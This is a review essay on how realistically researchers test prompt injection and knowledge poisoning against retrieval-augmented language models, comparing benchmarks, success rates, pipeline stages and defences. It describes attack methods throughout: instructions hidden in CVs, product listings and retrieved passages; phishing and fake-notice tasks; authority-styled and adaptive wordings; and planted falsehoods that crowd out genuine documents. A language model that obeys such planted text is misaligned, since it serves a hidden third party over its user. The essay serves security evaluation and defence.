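# How realistic are tests of prompt injection against retrieval-augmented language models?

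## What a prompt-injection test on a retrieval system measures

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an application looks up documents relevant to a question and gives them to a large language model to answer from. Developers use RAG to supply facts that were not in the model's training data, such as a company's travel policy or last week's news, and they can change those facts by changing the documents, without retraining the model. Search engines that write their own answers work this way, and so do some shopping assistants and chatbots that answer questions from a firm's files.

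Many of those documents come from strangers, since anyone can put up a web page or send an email. A language model receives its instructions and the documents as one run of text, with nothing built in to separate them, so it can treat a sentence in a document as a command. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In August 2026 OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, ranked prompt injection first among the risks to language-model applications for the third time running, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports relatively few recorded incidents. Estimates of the danger therefore depend heavily on tests, which differ a great deal in what they include.

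### One question through the pipeline

Suppose an employee asks the company assistant how to submit a travel reimbursement, which *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses as an example of a natural query. Much of the work that determines the answer happens before the employee types anything. Software collects the company's documents and cuts each one into passages, or chunks. *Rag 'n Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino, 2024) reviews the documentation of three popular developer frameworks (LangChain, LlamaIndex and Haystack) and gives a default chunk size of 1,000 characters. Neighbouring chunks overlap by 200 characters, so that the sentence holding the answer is more likely to appear whole in at least one of them. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and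 a database indexes the vectors.

The question gets a vector of its own. The retriever, the component that scores every stored text against the question, compares the two, most often by the cosine of the angle between them:

score(q, d) = E(q) · E(d) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(d)‖)

Here E(q) is the vector of the question and E(d) is the vector of a chunk. The retriever returns the K chunks with the highest scores, called the top-K. *Rag 'n Roll* uses K = 6 by default. Some systems instead score chunks by the words they share with the question, usually with an older formula called BM25, and some combine the two methods.

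Fast scoring is imprecise, so a developer may add a reranker, a slower and more accurate model that reorders the retrieved texts before some of them are passed on. The default configuration in *Rag 'n Roll* has no reranker. A reranker can keep a document from reaching the language model. In the pipeline built for *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the retriever passes ten documents to the reranker, which passes on only five, so a document it ranks sixth does not reach the language model.

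The system then assembles a prompt. The simplest systems copy the surviving chunks and the question into a template. Others give the model one chunk at a time and merge or rank the partial answers. Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, call this step underexplored, since length limits, passage order and truncation all affect what the model receives. Finally, the generator, which is the language model, writes the answer or, in an agent, calls a tool. For example, it might fill in the reimbursement form as well as explain it.

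### Planted instructions and planted falsehoods

The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, separates direct from indirect prompt injection by who carries it out. In direct injection, the attacker is the system's primary user, such as a visitor who tells an airline's chatbot to drop its house style and reply only in limericks. In indirect injection, a third party controls a resource that the system will take in, and the user may well be the victim. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiter's software that scores CVs with a language model, and a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

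Knowledge poisoning needs no instruction. The attacker plants false statements in the documents, and the model uses them as it would any others. In the running example in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), someone asks who the chief executive of OpenAI is, and the planted texts lead the system to answer "Tim Cook". Knowledge poisoning also differs from poisoning a model's training data because, as *ToxicRAG* (2026) points out, the attacker changes only the external documents, not the model. The same paper calls planted misinformation "related to, but distinct from" prompt injection.

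Much of the literature still treats prompt injection and knowledge poisoning as overlapping categories. NIST lists knowledge-base poisoning as one technique of indirect injection. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead classes some injections as poisoning. It sorts attacks by the first point in the pipeline where the attacker acts, so a document carrying commands counts as knowledge poisoning if the attacker put it in the corpus before retrieval. By contrast, OWASP's 2026 list keeps prompt injection, data and model poisoning, and misinformation as separate entries, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

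The confusion between the two attacks is understandable. Both use the same channel, and both fail if the retriever doesn't return the planted text. Zou and colleagues distinguish their method from prompt injection, but still used injection as a baseline for comparison. In question answering, the distinction breaks down, as Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in *PIArena*. The user wants an answer drawn from the documents and the attacker wants a different answer drawn from them, so the planted text doesn't need to contain a command, and the attack reduces to disinformation.

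The distinction between overt instructions and planted falsehoods still matters when reading the results, because a defence can work against one and do nothing against the other. Geng and colleagues tested PIGuard, a detector of injected prompts, on questions from the Natural Questions dataset. It cut the attacker's success rate from 68% to 23% for overt instructions, but the rate for planted falsehoods stayed at 81%.

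"False statements" may be too narrow a description of what people plant. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) studies documents that are accurate but present only one side of a dispute, and notes that most poisoning studies consider only answers that can be checked for correctness.

### Success as a product of three probabilities

Nearly all of these tests report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases that met the attacker's stated goal under the test's own definition of success. Zou and colleagues measure the fraction of target questions that receive the attacker's chosen answer. Geng and colleagues measure the fraction of samples in which the model carries out the injected task, as judged by a second language model. The choice of definition can change the reported rate. In *Rag 'n Roll*, most attacks settle at an ASR of around 40%, or as high as 60% if answers containing both the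 right reply and the attacker's count as successes.

A planted text has to get through the whole pipeline before it can do anything, so the rate that matters for a deployed system is end-to-end success:

P(end-to-end success) = P(retrieved) × P(reaches the generator, given retrieved) × P(model complies, given it was reached)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds because each event contains the next. Yin and colleagues define a yes-or-no indicator for each stage and state the nesting outright: success at the generator implies that the document was in the generator's input, which implies that it was among the retrieved candidates. ("Complies" is a loose word for poisoning, where it means only that the model gives the answer the planted text supports.)

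Yin and colleagues built a shopping assistant over Amazon product listings. For each of 200 queries, they added a fixed override instruction to the text of a product that ranked tenth, then re-indexed the altered corpus. With BM25 as the retriever, the altered listing was among the ten candidates for 50.5% of the queries, in the generator's input for 15.5%, and among the final recommendations for 12%. The 12% success rate is therefore the product of three factors, 0.505, 0.307 and 0.774. When the researchers fixed the candidate list with the altered listing already on it, the first factor became 1 and the same attack succeeded on 41% of the queries.

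The third factor also changed. With the list held fixed, the attack worked in 82 of the 130 cases (63%) where the listing reached the generator. In the full pipeline, it worked in 24 of 31 (77%). With only 31 cases, the difference could be chance, but there is no reason to expect the two rates to match, because the listings that get through retrieval are not a random sample of those attacked. So multiplying one paper's compliance rate by another paper's retrieval rate does not give a reliable end-to-end rate for either system.

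Few tests measure all three factors. Chang and colleagues list three common ways of guaranteeing the first, retrieval of the malicious text: put it in the latest email and have the user ask about the latest email, build a corpus that contains nothing else, or require the user's question to contain special trigger words. Such guarantees distort the result most when the attacker has not tailored the text for retrieval. Across 11 standard search corpora, the same researchers found that the retriever never returned untailored malicious text for natural questions, so the product of the three factors was zero. With tailored text, they report retrieval close to 100%. Other studies measure only how high a manipulated document climbs in the ranking, without running a generator to see whether the document affects the output.

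The attacker must first get the text into the corpus, a step that the product leaves out and most tests take for granted. De Stefano and colleagues assume that the system has correctly indexed the malicious document. Zou and colleagues make a similar assumption and support it with an outside estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. That estimate is weak evidence about a company's private files.

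### Five kinds of test

The tests differ in how much of a working system they contain. In a fixed-context test, the experimenter puts the malicious text directly into the model's input, with no retrieval. *PIArena* does this even with datasets drawn from RAG research. Each of its samples has an instruction, a context and an injected task, and the platform inserts the attacker's text into the context at a chosen position. In a controlled pipeline test, a pipeline that the experimenters assembled themselves must retrieve the malicious text from a research corpus, as in *PoisonedRAG* and the shopping assistant of Yin and colleagues. A framework-built test uses an application built with a standard developer framework such as LangChain, usually with its default settings. *Rag 'n Roll* is the clearest example.

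A simulated service imitates a product more fully by giving the application a user task, tools and defences, but it has no real users. One example is AgentDojo, an evaluation framework that tests whether data returned by external tools can hijack an AI agent. The last type, live-system tests, covers products in use and malicious content found on the web. Early live-system tests were demonstrations on Microsoft's Bing Chat.

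| Kind of test | P(retrieved) | P(reaches the generator, given retrieved) | P(model complies, given it was reached) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-context | Set to 1 | Set to 1 | Measured |
| Controlled pipeline | Measured | Measured if the pipeline has a reranker, otherwise close to 1 | Usually measured |
| Framework-built | Measured | Depends on the configuration; often no reranker | Measured |
| Simulated service | Varies; 1 if the user's task leads straight to the planted item | Varies | Measured, often through tool calls |
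| Live system | Part of the outcome, seldom visible on its own | Part of the outcome, seldom visible on its own | Part of the outcome, seldom visible on its own |

The order runs roughly from least to most realistic, but it is a convenience rather than an agreed standard. Xu and colleagues reviewed 135 works on RAG security and found no shared harness for comparing defences against a standard set of attacks. They describe headline success rates from different studies as "not directly rankable". NIST likewise finds that results in research on machine learning attacks and defences are "routinely incomparable" because papers start from different assumptions. The table also shows that the order is imperfect, since a simulated service may include a mailbox, a calendar and a defence but skip the retrieval step that a plain controlled pipeline includes.

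### Realism along separate dimensions

The realism of a prompt-injection test can vary across its parts: the pipeline, the corpus, the user's question, the application task, the attacker and any defences. Its designers can make any of these realistic while leaving the rest artificial.

The corpus in *PoisonedRAG* is realistic at least in size. The Natural Questions version holds 2,681,468 clean texts, and the attacker adds five for each question targeted. The attacker cannot read that corpus or query the language model, which is also a reasonable restriction. But the attacker knows the target question in advance, whereas real users phrase things as they like. De Stefano and colleagues loosen this assumption a little by letting their attacker know a possible question but not the exact wording. Xu and colleagues find that 31 of the 64 papers in their survey that mainly present attacks aim at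 an effect across questions or records that the attacker does not know beforehand, but only one of the 15 evaluation studies centres on that situation.

Yin and colleagues' shopping assistant has a realistic pipeline, but they acknowledge that it is less realistic in other ways. All the listings come from one retailer, and each has only a title and a description. A real assistant could also use ratings, reviews and sales history, which an attacker would struggle to forge. One model, Qwen3-8B, does both the reranking and the generation. Deployed systems may also rewrite the user's query, personalise the results or moderate the answer, and any of these steps could help or hinder an attack.

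*PIArena* is nearly the reverse. It has no retriever, but Geng and colleagues designed the task and the attacker carefully. They wrote injected tasks to fit each document, with aims a criminal or a rival might have: phishing links, product promotion, false notices that the user's access has expired, and fake system failures. Older benchmarks often have the attacker ask for something pointless, such as the name of the longest river in the world. The *PIArena* attacker can also adapt, changing the attack in response to the defence and to earlier failures. Against one defence, PISanitizer, a fixed attack had an average success rate of 4%, while the adaptive attack averaged 86%. A test with a realistic pipeline but only the fixed attack would have missed this weakness. *PIArena*, however, cannot measure how often a search would have returned any of its texts.

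Whether a test result means what it appears to mean depends on several kinds of validity. Internal validity is whether the stated cause produced the result. Yin and colleagues protect it by running their pipeline on the clean corpus first, which shows where a product ranked before any tampering. External validity is whether the result holds for other models, documents and users. Testing one 8-billion-parameter model on one retailer's listings leaves that open. Construct validity is whether the score measures what it is named for. On the Natural Questions samples in *PIArena*, the attack success rate is 3% even without an attack, because some of the users' tasks overlap with the injected ones and the judging model classifies ordinary answers as hijacked.

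## Tests that place the malicious text directly in the prompt

In a fixed-context test, the experimenter takes a task that a user might set, such as summarising an email, inserts the attacker's text into the email, and gives the model the task and the altered email. The output shows whether the model did the user's task, the attacker's or both. Researchers do not have to index documents or run a retriever, so they can easily try thousands of cases and repeat the same cases on another model.

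### The procedure

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, gave the procedure a formal description that later benchmarks follow closely. The user's task, which they call the target task, consists of an instruction and some data. An employer might instruct a model to decide whether an applicant has three years' experience with a piece of software, and supply the applicant's CV as the data. The attacker's task, called the injected task, has an instruction and data of its own. If f is the model, s is the user's instruction and x is the clean data, the model normally returns

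f(s ⊕ x)

where ⊕ means that one text follows the other. The attacker changes only the data, from x to x′, so under attack the model returns

f(s ⊕ x′)

The applicant in this example can edit the CV but not the employer's instruction, and doesn't know the wording of the instruction or which model will read the CV.

The experimenter can put the injected text at the start, middle or end of the data, and the user's instruction before or after the data. The injected text can be a bare request, or it can include extra wording meant to draw the model away from the user's task. The experimenter also has to define success, which is difficult when the two tasks are similar. If the user and the attacker each want a message classified as spam or not spam, the answer "not spam" could belong to either task. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing messages whose correct labels differ.

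### Two benchmarks from 2023

Open-Prompt-Injection, the benchmark Liu and colleagues released with their paper, uses seven standard language tasks, including spam detection, grammar correction and summarisation. Each serves as both the user's task and the attacker's, which makes 49 combinations, and the injected text always comes at the end of the data. Across ten models, the strongest attack scored 0.62 for how well the models did the attacker's task, and 0.78 for how closely their answers matched the ones they gave when asked openly to do that task.

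The two measures differ because models do some tasks badly even without an attack. GPT-4 scored 0.41 on summarisation when the researchers asked for it directly, and between 0.38 and 0.42 when they injected the request. The injected request therefore worked about as well as the direct one, although a score of about 0.4 would by itself suggest a mediocre attack.

*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduces BIPIA, a benchmark that is closer to real products. Its tasks are answering questions about emails, web pages and tables, summarizing news articles, and helping with code. It has 86,250 test prompts, which cover 250 attacker goals and three insertion points. The average ASR over 25 models was 11.8%, and GPT-4 had the highest rate, at 31.0%. The paper describes an application that retrieves outside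 content, but the emails, pages and tables in the test come from existing datasets.

The layout of the prompt also affected the results in BIPIA. Injected text succeeded most often at the end of the document. GPT-4 followed it in 39% of summarisation cases, 28% of questions about web pages and 15% of questions about emails. Yi and colleagues suggest that the template explains the difference, because the user's question follows the document in the question-answering tasks, whereas nothing follows it in summarisation. In a RAG system, the developer writes the template and the ranking usually decides the order of the passages, so someone who plants a document has little control over where it appears in the prompt.

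Both groups found that more capable models were easier to hijack. Attack success correlated with model size at 0.63 in one benchmark and with a model's public rating at 0.64 in the other. Both groups suggested as an explanation that a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following the attacker's. More recent results don't fit this pattern neatly, partly because developers have begun to train models to resist injected text.

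Recent defences also now do well on these early tests. When Geng and colleagues ran eight of them on Open-Prompt-Injection, seven held the ASR to 7% or less, compared with 44% with no defence. Several of the same defences did much worse on *PIArena*, a newer platform that Geng and colleagues built.

### *PIArena*: realistic requests in a ready-made context

Besides the instruction, context and injected task, each *PIArena* sample has a category and a reference answer for each of the two tasks. The 1,700 samples come from 13 datasets. Four have short contexts: SQuAD v2 (questions about short passages) and three sets from the Dolly collection (questions, summaries and extraction tasks). Six have long contexts, such as government reports and computer code.

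The remaining three datasets, Natural Questions, MS-MARCO and HotpotQA, are labeled "RAG" and contribute 100 samples each. RAG researchers use all three, but each sample here comes with its context already filled in, so the label describes only where the questions come from. In a deployed system, the attacker alters a document first, and the altered document must then compete for a place in the results. The alteration can move the document up or down the ranking because it changes the words and the vector that the retriever scores.

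Geng and colleagues had GPT-5 write the attacker's requests to suit the instruction and context of each sample. The four kinds of request, from phishing to fake system failures, each make up a quarter of every dataset. They also told GPT-5 to avoid requests so harmful that a model would refuse them. For example, a false notice that the user's subscription has lapsed can make an assistant useless without requiring anything the model would refuse as dangerous.

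Besides the ASR, every run gets a utility score, which measures how well the model did the user's task. On the short datasets and the RAG sets, Qwen3-4B-Instruct determines both scores by judging, yes or no, whether the response completes the task. For utility on the long datasets, the researchers use standard measures such as overlap with a reference text. They checked 100 of the judge's decisions by hand and agreed with 98. Qwen3-4B-Instruct is also the default model under attack, so a small model often grades its own output.

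Utility and ASR can both be high. On Natural Questions, with an attack that combines several standard wordings, utility was 83% and ASR was 68%. So at least 51% of the answers satisfied both the user and the attacker, for instance by giving the right fact and then recommending a product. A user who gets such an answer has little reason to suspect an attack.

With no defence, the average ASR on Qwen3-4B-Instruct was 56% for the bare request, 72% for the combined wordings and 99% for an attacker who adapts to each failure. The bare request succeeded on 86% of SQuAD v2 samples but on only 49% for Natural Questions, 50% for HotpotQA and 35% for MS-MARCO. On a version of HotpotQA with contexts about five times as long, it succeeded on 14%. Length doesn't fully explain the low rate, since the bare request succeeded on 85% of samples when the task was to summarise government reports nearly as long.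 The model may ignore unrelated text when answering a narrow factual question, whereas a summary can include anything in the document. BIPIA's high rates for summarisation are consistent with this explanation.

Geng and colleagues also gave other models the SQuAD v2 samples with the bare request. The table shows results for eight of the ten models they tested.

| Model | User's task completed | Attacker's task completed |
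|---|---|---|
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 97% | 31% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 81% | 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 76% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 56% | 86% |
| Llama3.3-70B-Instruct | 66% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 92% |

Size and general ability predict little about how well a model resists injection in these tests. Gemini-3-Pro did about as badly as a model with four billion parameters, and Claude-Sonnet-4.5 did far better than either. Training against injection doesn't guarantee resistance either, since GPT-4o-mini was still vulnerable after OpenAI trained it specifically to resist such attacks.

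Readers also need to know utility to interpret a defence. The detector AttentionTracker brought the ASR on all three RAG sets to zero by rejecting nearly everything, so utility on those sets fell to between 0% and 2% even with no attack. SecAlign++, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, cut the average ASR for the combined wordings from 72% to 7%, but it also lowered utility on clean samples from 74% to 58%.

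### System prompts from real developers

The user's instruction in these benchmarks is usually short and written by the researchers, while commercial developers tend to write much longer ones. In *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference affects the results. They randomly drew 30 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, from a public collection of more than 200. The prompts came from GPTs, the custom chatbots that people build and share on ChatGPT. The researchers compared these 30 with the seven tasks from Open-Prompt-Injection, using one user input for each task.

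They also varied what the attacker asked for and how the attack was worded. Of the 185 injected tasks, 86 comply with the model companies' usage policies, such as a request to analyse car sales, and 99 break them, such as requests for help with fraud or malware. Of the 21 attack wordings, 5 are simple and 16 are elaborate. Two kinds of target task, two kinds of request and two kinds of wording make eight settings. Combining all 37 target tasks, 185 injected tasks and 21 wordings gives 143,745 queries. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, counting an attack as successful if the response was relevant to the injected task and was not a refusal. Its judgements matched the researchers' own labels 92% of the time on a test set.

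On Llama 3, the attack success rate averaged 11.86% for the laboratory tasks and 32.04% for the developers' system prompts. The eight settings on that model were as follows:

| Attacker's request | Wording | Laboratory tasks | Developers' system prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with usage policies | Simple | 33.65% | 71.50% |
| Complies with usage policies | Elaborate | 14.80% | 46.43% |
| Breaks usage policies | Simple | 10.53% | 20.13% |
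| Breaks usage policies | Elaborate | 3.79% | 12.55% |

The developers' prompts had the higher rate in every row, and also on the other two models in the main experiment, Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini. On the newer GPT-5-mini, the averages were 6.62% and 28.3%. Simple wordings worked better than elaborate ones throughout. Cui and colleagues attribute this to simple wordings resembling ordinary user input and to safety training already covering elaborate ones.

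The attacker's choice of request mattered at least as much as the system prompt. With the developers' prompts and simple wordings, the attack success rate was 71.50% for compliant requests and 20.13% for policy-breaking ones. A benchmark's designers can therefore substantially change the rate they report by choosing what the attacker requests. *PIArena* uses the easier kind of request because it excludes anything a model would refuse.

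Cui and colleagues attribute the gap between laboratory and developers' prompts to how open-ended the task is. The most vulnerable system prompt in their appendix, with an average ASR of 63% on Llama 3, sets up a companion chatbot that plays an anime character and will talk about anything. When the user asked about a favourite anime and the injected text asked about electric car sales, the chatbot discussed car sales in character. A spam detector, which may answer only "spam" or "not spam", had an average ASR of 6%. Given the same injected request, it classified the message. When a system prompt permits almost any topic, the model can mistake the injected task for a second request from the user.

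This is a reasonable account, but it depends partly on where the injected text sits. In the paper's worked examples, the text comes straight after the user's own input, with no document around it, so it is easy to mistake for something the user typed. In a RAG system, a planted instruction would sit inside a retrieved passage, which might make the gap smaller. The gap might also be smaller for a company assistant whose developer has told it to answer only from the firm's files, since that prompt is more like the spam detector's than the companion's.

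To look for a cause inside the model, the researchers also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of Llama 3's attention goes to the original instruction. Without an attack, it was 0.693 for the developers' prompts and 0.631 for the laboratory tasks. Under attack with compliant requests and elaborate wordings, it fell to 0.361 and 0.360, respectively. Cui and colleagues attribute the greater vulnerability of the developers' prompts to the larger fall. But the final values are almost identical, while the attack success rates were 46.43% and 14.80%, so attention to the instruction cannot account for the gap by itself.

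The abstract describes the targets as "37 real-world applications", which could mislead people who read only the abstract, because the targets are the 30 published system prompts plus the seven laboratory tasks. The researchers ran these on Llama 3, Mixtral and two OpenAI models, and did not attack the live GPTs, to avoid harming them. They also excluded tools. The experiment therefore shows how models behave under real developers' instructions, but without any filters, files or actions that the finished products may have.

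Testing defences only on laboratory tasks can still overstate how well they work. With SecAlign, an earlier relative of SecAlign++, the ASR on Llama 3 was 0.39% for the laboratory tasks but 10.18% with the developers' prompts.

### Longer documents and different wordings

The text around an injected instruction can matter as much as the system prompt. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *LongPIBench* that most earlier benchmarks use contexts of tens to a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of one), whereas real documents run to thousands. Their four tasks are reviewing a scientific paper, screening a CV, reviewing a code change and summarising an email thread. The attacker's aim fits the task, such as a high score for the paper or a place on the shortlist.

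One of their attacks is written as a message from somebody in authority. Averaged over the four tasks, it succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-5.6, compared with 8% of the time when the attacker's preferred outcome occurred without an attack. The baseline is useful because some papers deserve a high score and some applicants belong on the shortlist. Results can also depend heavily on an attack's wording. On GPT-4.1's email summaries, five older attacks succeeded in at most 2% of cases and this one in 68%, so a test using only the older five would have made the model look almost immune.

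Attacks on MetaSecAlign 8B, a model trained to resist injection, succeeded 0% or 1% of the time in three older benchmarks and 78% of the time in *LongPIBench*. The paper attributes the difference to document length and states that the attack was the same in each case. However, for each defence, the *LongPIBench* figure matches the average for the authority attack, which is not the attack named in the comparison. Some of the rise may therefore come from the attack's wording. A separate experiment that varied the amount of harmless text did find an effect of length, but the researchers can't yet say whether the extra text dilutes the defence or only changes the relative positions of the instructions.

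### Compliance, with reading taken for granted

Fixed-context tests work well for comparing models. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 followed 31% of the injected requests in one set of samples and Gemini-3-Pro followed 83% of the same requests in the same passages, so retrieval cannot explain the difference. Results from separate benchmarks are harder to compare. GPT-4o followed a bare injected request in 92% of the SQuAD v2 samples in *PIArena* but in 1% of the email summaries in *LongPIBench*. The injected text was in the prompt in both tests, but the tasks, documents and attackers' aims differed, so a model has no single compliance rate that a developer could apply to a new product.

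These tests also don't measure whether the model would have read the text in the first place. That hardly matters for some applications. Recruitment software reads every CV it receives, and a reviewing tool reads the paper its user uploads, so a fixed-context test covers most of the attack. In a RAG system, however, the end-to-end rate could be zero even though *PIArena* records 49% for the bare request on Natural Questions, because Chang and colleagues never saw a retriever return untailored malicious text for a natural question. The rate could also be well above zero if the attacker can edit a page that already ranks well.

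It is tempting to treat the fixed-context score as a worst case. The chance of end-to-end success is a product of probabilities, so it can't exceed any one of them:

P(end-to-end success) ≤ P(model complies, given it was reached)

The inequality is sound, but its right-hand side refers to a particular attack on a particular system, in the cases where the planted text gets through. A fixed-context test estimates compliance from cases the experimenter chose instead, and the rate can differ in a full pipeline, as it did for Yin and colleagues. The deployed system may have a more permissive system prompt than the test, as the companion chatbot did, or a template that puts the documents last. An attacker may find better wording than the experimenter did, or adapt after each failure. They may also plant several documents that support one another, as Zou and colleagues did with five texts per question,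 whereas the benchmarks described here place one injected task in each context.

Even a true upper limit on the success rate per attempt would not be an upper limit on risk, which also depends on the number of attempts and the harm from each success. An assistant that reads every message sent to a large company gives attackers a great many attempts. The harm depends on what the assistant can do, so a 2% success rate might be tolerable if the worst outcome is a strange summary, but much less so if the assistant could send money.

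## Tests in which the malicious text must first be retrieved

In a controlled pipeline test, a retriever must find the malicious text before the language model can read it. The attack can fail at this step if other documents match the question better, so the outcome depends on what else is in the collection and on what the attacker knew when writing the text.

### Building the test

Most researchers start from a public set of questions that comes with its own documents. Natural Questions pairs Google searches with about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. HotpotQA has 5.2 million passages, and its questions need facts from more than one of them. MS-MARCO pairs Bing searches with 8.8 million web passages. The researchers pick target questions, often 100, and a wrong answer for each. They choose an embedding model, a generator and a value of K, then add the planted texts to the corpus and ask the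 target questions. A second language model usually judges whether each answer matches the attacker's.

Many later tests follow PoisonedRAG, in which Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each target question. On Natural Questions, the system gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time, even though the attacker had no access to the retriever. Five texts among 2.7 million can be enough because the generator reads only the top five passages, and the planted texts can fill all five places. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) reran the attack in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, and planted texts took about 96% of those places. In most runs, then, the model received almost no genuine passages that could contradict the false ones.

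Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, consider it unrealistic to rely on several planted texts per question, because an attacker may not be able to plant enough to outnumber the correct ones. (Several people worked on both papers.) They ran 50 Natural Questions queries through a clean system and found that, for most queries, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer, so five planted texts would easily make up a majority. Their attack, CorruptRAG, uses one planted text per question. With GPT-4o-mini as the generator, its two versions succeeded on 97% and 95% of the Natural Questions targets, compared with 69% for PoisonedRAG under the same limit.

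Some test pipelines are far smaller. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) built a customer-support chatbot over 500 documents of product information and frequently asked questions, with a retriever that returns the top three chunks. The average ASR over three models was 71.4% without defences and 11.3% with the framework. But 184 of the 284 attacks are direct injections, which a user types into the chat and which need no retrieval. The 71.4% therefore mainly reflects those attacks, and it doesn't show how often the retriever returned a planted document. A pipeline like this is useful for checking that a defence works when its parts are connected, but it is weak evidence about how hard it would be to get a document into the results of a large, crowded collection.

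### Natural questions and unadapted text

Chang and colleagues (USENIX Security, 2026) used 11 corpora from BEIR, a collection that covers subjects such as finance, medicine and fact-checking. They took 100 questions from each corpus, planted one text for each question, and checked whether it was among the top five results.

The retriever never returned the malicious text unless the researchers had adapted it for retrieval. A bare instruction to a language model has little in common with a question about tax or vitamins, so its vector lies far from the question's. In one experiment, the cosine similarity between a question and an unadapted text was around −0.1, while the genuine documents in the top five results in these corpora typically scored well above 0.6.

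Adapted text did far better, reaching the top five for nearly every question in seven of the corpora, including Natural Questions and HotpotQA. In MS-MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of debating arguments, the rate was typically above 80%, so the abstract's figure of "near-100%" across all 11 corpora is slightly too high. The researchers also compared eight embedding models, some of them commercial, on one corpus of financial questions. The larger and newer models gave no more protection than the rest.

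The retrieval rate of zero for unadapted text applies only to an instruction on its own, with no relevant text around it. An instruction inside an otherwise relevant document can be retrieved. For example, Yin and colleagues' altered product listings reached the retriever's top ten for half of the queries, because each was a real listing for the kind of product the shopper wanted. A cruder text that simply includes the user's question reached the top five for only about 20% of the ArguAna questions, but in PoisonedRAG, where an attacker without access to the retriever also relies on resemblance to the question, such text filled nearly all the places in the retrieved results.

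### Corpus size and competition

A planted text p gets into the top K if it scores higher than the genuine document ranked K:

score(q, p) > s_K(q)

where s_K(q) is the Kth-highest score among the genuine documents for question q. Adding a million documents about other subjects leaves s_K(q) where it was. Adding five that answer the question may raise it a great deal. Size therefore matters only so far as a bigger corpus contains more close matches.

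Chang and colleagues found no correlation between corpus size and the success of their attack. MS-MARCO, with 8.8 million passages, was somewhat harder to attack, but FEVER, with 5.4 million, was as easy to attack as corpora of a few thousand passages. The score of the fifth-ranked genuine document was a better explanation. In NFCorpus, a small medical collection, that score averaged about 0.64 and the attack never failed. In MS-MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for the questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those where it failed.

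Enlarging a single corpus does make poisoning somewhat less effective. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) tests a different poisoning attack on samples of Wikipedia ranging from 100,000 to 21 million passages. The share of questions with a planted text in the top ten fell from 86.4% to 74.2%, a modest drop for a corpus 210 times as large. The ASR fell further, by 18.3 percentage points, perhaps because the generator also received better genuine passages. The samples don't reproduce the standard full-Wikipedia test, so the trend is more reliable than the exact rates.

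The choice of documents for a smaller sample matters for the same reason. *ToxicRAG* varies the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 HotpotQA documents but always keeps those relevant to its 100 target questions. Even the smallest version therefore includes the strongest competitors, and the larger versions add only random documents. The paper cautions that this experiment does not measure performance on the full index. If researchers drew a small sample without keeping the relevant documents, the planted text might face no serious competition.

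The number of planted texts also matters. When the system retrieves five texts (K = 5), one planted text gets in by beating the fifth-best genuine document, but five planted texts fill every place only if they all beat the best one. Planting more texts may therefore do more to push out genuine documents than to raise the chance that a planted text is read. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, using SciFact, a set of scientific claims with 5,183 documents. When the attacker knew the whole question, a single planted text always reached the top ten. Planting five couldn't improve on that, but it cut the share of questions with any relevant document in the top ten from 64.7% to 54.7%.

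### Knowledge of the question and the retriever

Nearly all of these attackers know the question in advance. Chang and colleagues use "natural" to describe how a question reads, but they prepare each planted text for one particular question, so the attacker doesn't have to guess it.

Sung and colleagues varied how much of the question the attacker knew. They used a retriever that combines BM25 with an older method of comparing meanings, planted five texts per question, and counted how often at least one reached the top ten results. For the 162 SciFact questions with at least eight significant words, an attacker who knew two of those words, chosen at random (about 20% of them), succeeded 39.5% of the time. With four words, or about 40%, the rate was 89.5%. The rate with two words was higher on NFCorpus, at 84.8%, but the questions there average only about 2.5 significant words, and two words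 cover the whole question more than half the time.

This suggests that an attacker doesn't need the exact wording of users' questions. When Chang and colleagues paraphrased the questions, retrieval of the adapted text dropped by less than 10% on most corpora. An attacker could reasonably expect employees to ask about travel reimbursement, and might not need to know how they would phrase the question. However, neither experiment tested an attacker who doesn't know what people will ask about. Sung and colleagues measured only retrieval, so their percentages are not rates of successful attacks.

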